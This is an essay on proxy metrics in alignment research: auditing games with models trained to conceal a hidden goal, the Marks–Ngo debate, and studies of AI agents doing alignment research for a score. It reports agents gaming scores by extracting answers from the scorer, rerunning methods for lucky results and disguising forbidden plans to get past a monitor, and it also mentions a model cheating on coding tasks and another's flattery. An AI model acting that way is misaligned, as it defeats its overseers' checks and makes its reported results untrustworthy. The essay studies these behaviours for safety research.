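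Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic have little to do with scores. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Incidents in which models attacked real systems have also created demand for investigations of what the model was "thinking". The change therefore shows that interpretability has more urgent uses than in 2024. It is only weak evidence that proxy tasks produce better research, particularly since Lindsey had commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, so the two teams' views are not independent.

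### Auditing games

The proxy task of extracting a hidden goal comes from an auditing game that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue whatever reward models would rate highly and not to reveal this goal. Teams of investigators who did not know the goal then tried to find it. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a team with only ordinary access to the model failed. People who already knew the goal later compared eight techniques, and searching the training data and examining a sparse autoencoder's patterns worked best.

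The organisers know which flaws they planted, so they can correct investigators who report that a model seems fine, and count how many of those flaws the investigators missed. With an ordinary model, they can only check the flaws that somebody reports.

Sam Marks proposed building a measure of progress in alignment auditing in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025). The title refers to fields where everyone knows which number should improve, such as a system's speed. Alignment has no such number, so, Marks argues, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few prominent people set the direction, and researchers learn whether a project went well mainly from how people receive the paper.

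Marks proposes having an AI agent play the auditing game many times with a standard set of tools, then many times with one more tool added. The added tool's score is the change in how often the agent finds the flaw. For example, researchers who study model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model, usually test a method by checking whether its output looks sensible. Under the proposal, they would test whether the method helps an agent discover that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned.

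An AI auditor matters because a person can play each game only once before knowing the answer, while researchers can start a fresh agent for every attempt. They need many attempts to measure how much a tool helps. Suppose an agent finds the flaw in 20 of 50 games without a tool and 30 of 50 with it. The gain of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so luck could explain a good part of it. With 500 games with the tool and 500 without, the standard error would be about 3.

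Marks called this the right kind of measure, but not yet a finished one. His colleagues had only one good test model for open-ended audits, so they had to use it both to tune their agents and to evaluate them. Tuning is risky here because most of an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher who knows that a test model sabotages the training of its successor could reveal the answer with a few words in the agent's instructions.

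### The argument between Marks and Ngo

Ngo objected to the whole idea, arguing that great science comes from new ways of seeing a subject, which nobody can compare with the old ways on a numerical scale. In Ngo's view, machine learning became a field that improves numbers instead of explaining how AI systems think, and this is a large part of why alignment is a problem. Making alignment research more like the rest of machine learning would therefore steer people away from what it ought to contribute.

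Marks answered that researchers can demonstrate an insight by using it to solve a problem nobody else can solve. In 1945, physicists showed they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks also thought Ngo's argument counted against setting any concrete problem in advance, even one without a numerical measure.

Ngo largely accepted that description. Ngo argued that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Predicting what the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have had no idea which one would lead to Newton's physics. In such cases a bad metric is worse than none, because it confuses people who would otherwise have kept looking. Ngo even thought the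 troubles Marks listed were healthy. Newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing and learning to judge research is the main skill they need.

Marks agreed that bad metrics and badly chosen problems are worse than none. But Marks was proposing one particular measure, after thinking deeply about auditing and making several technical advances. Ngo had not said what was wrong with that measure, and Marks asked for an argument about auditing games rather than about measurement in general.

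Sparse autoencoders offer some support for Ngo, because their scores depend on a theory. A low reconstruction error is valuable mainly if the network is tangled and needs a second model to untangle it. Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the evidence for this tangling. In newer image models with ordinary changes to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret directly. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it is right, researchers spent years improving their solutions to the wrong problem.

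Auditing games assume much less. A method that finds hidden goals is useful whatever theory of neural networks turns out to be true, and a researcher with a new theory can enter the same game as everyone else. The measure holds up fairly well against Ngo's objection as a way to compare tools, but not as a job description for the field, and Marks did offer it as the job of an auditing researcher. Another commenter defended that ambition on the grounds that alignment is an engineering goal. As long as results are hard to verify, researchers have to rely on one another's reputations, and a shared test would at least reduce that reliance.

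### Planted flaws and natural ones

The objection Marks had asked for, that researchers might develop methods that work only on planted flaws, came mostly from other readers and from Marks's own appendix. The first test model had learned its goal partly from documents that more or less stated it, so an investigator who found one of them understood most of the flaw. In a real model, the cause of a flaw could be spread across millions of ordinary examples. The test model's training had also made it strange in ways unrelated to its goal.

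Current models are also bad at hiding information. One reader pointed out that simply questioning them works very well, which makes it hard to build a test that rewards more sophisticated methods, but did not expect questioning to work on the systems that would be most dangerous. Another wrote that even a method that found the planted flaw every time would not persuade them that a new model was aligned, since a capable model might exploit whatever the auditors had failed to measure.

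Marks suggests testing auditors on flaws that arose naturally and were discovered after release, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. An auditor that missed these would clearly be inadequate, but finding them would show only that it can find what users also found. People worry most about flaws that users would miss.

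Good test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the first took one person eight to 12 months of full-time work, about 30 per cent of it spent on getting a new training technique to work. A similar one might now take one and a half to three months, so a large lab could build several, with different flaws planted in different ways. Anthropic has since introduced introspection adapters, a technique that trains a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning, and says that it generalises to models fine-tuned in very different ways. This eases the worry that a method depends on how the flaw was planted, but it does not show whether the technique would work on a flaw that nobody planted.

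### AI agents that do alignment research for a score

A score that is good enough to guide people can also guide machines. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

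PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (best student − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the strong model trained on its answers 65 per cent, and the strong model trained on correct answers 80 per cent, then training on the weak teacher's answers recovers 5 of the 20 percentage points between the weak teacher and the best result. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 5/20, or 0.25.

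Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their test results, and 0.97 is probably too high.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right, or simply ran the code. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours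 of work.

The gains transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas from the chat data on maths and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on coding. They then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements.

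*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a more careful design. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small open models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without seeing the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. A monitor read their code before it ran, and an automatic check disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

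The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost all of the gains also appeared in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

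The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring one would score about 5 points above its true performance. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and the hidden benchmark and the audit are the right response to it.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one lucky rerun reached the top three. The true rate may be higher, because the reviewer that confirmed each case was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

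They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 per cent. But in this experiment Sonnet was optimising for results on Petri, so the Petri audit was no longer an independent check. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

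Outside alignment research, the evidence on gaming is mixed. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train models to do well on benchmarks, GPT-5.1 Codex Max gamed one benchmark with three of the four models it trained, although the agents generally knew the rules against training on test data. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents were repeatedly rewritten and selected by a score, but they cheated less and less on a type of task that the score did not cover. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused this.

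Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. A field that handed all its research to such agents would be choosing problems on a large scale because they are easy to measure. Wen and colleagues hope instead that agents will take over the well-defined problems and leave people more time for the vague ones. That depends on whether funders will pay for work on vague problems when a few thousand dollars spent on agents can produce rising scores on well-defined ones.

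### Safeguards

An unseen test protects against gaming only if it lacks the original test's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues used harder maths and coding problems as an unseen check, but methods that exploited patterns in the original data also passed it, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. They recommend entirely new datasets. A test also stops being unseen once researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, so they kept the Petri audit for the final check.

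Using several proxies helped in the same study. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. To combine the scores, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that achieves 90 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on the third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so it ranks below a method that achieves 50 per cent on all three. This stops an agent from ignoring a benchmark, but it can't help with a fault that every benchmark misses.

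Researchers can also try to break a proxy before anyone relies on it. The DeepMind team advises people to do this to their own tasks, but designers may struggle to see flaws in their own measures, as Wen and colleagues discovered. Their agents would be good at finding such flaws. Before rewarding a new benchmark, a funder could pay for agents to spend a few days trying to raise the score without improving the model, which would cost little compared with a year of misdirected grants.

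The remaining safeguard is to give the most credit for solving problems that rival methods can't. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly misled the researchers, then disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods did about as well even at spotting poor-quality data, one of the uses that had seemed most promising. In the discussion of Marks's proposal, a reader argued that a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent matters much less than one that works on a test model where every existing method fails. Marks took the smaller gains more seriously, but agreed that building such models was the hard part.

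This safeguard also partly answers Ngo's objection. Nobody can write a test for a theory that nobody has thought of, but Marks points out that a researcher can have the insight first and then construct a simplified problem that it ought to solve. The researcher will naturally choose a problem that suits the theory, so success should count for little until people who favour other methods have seriously tried to solve the same problem.
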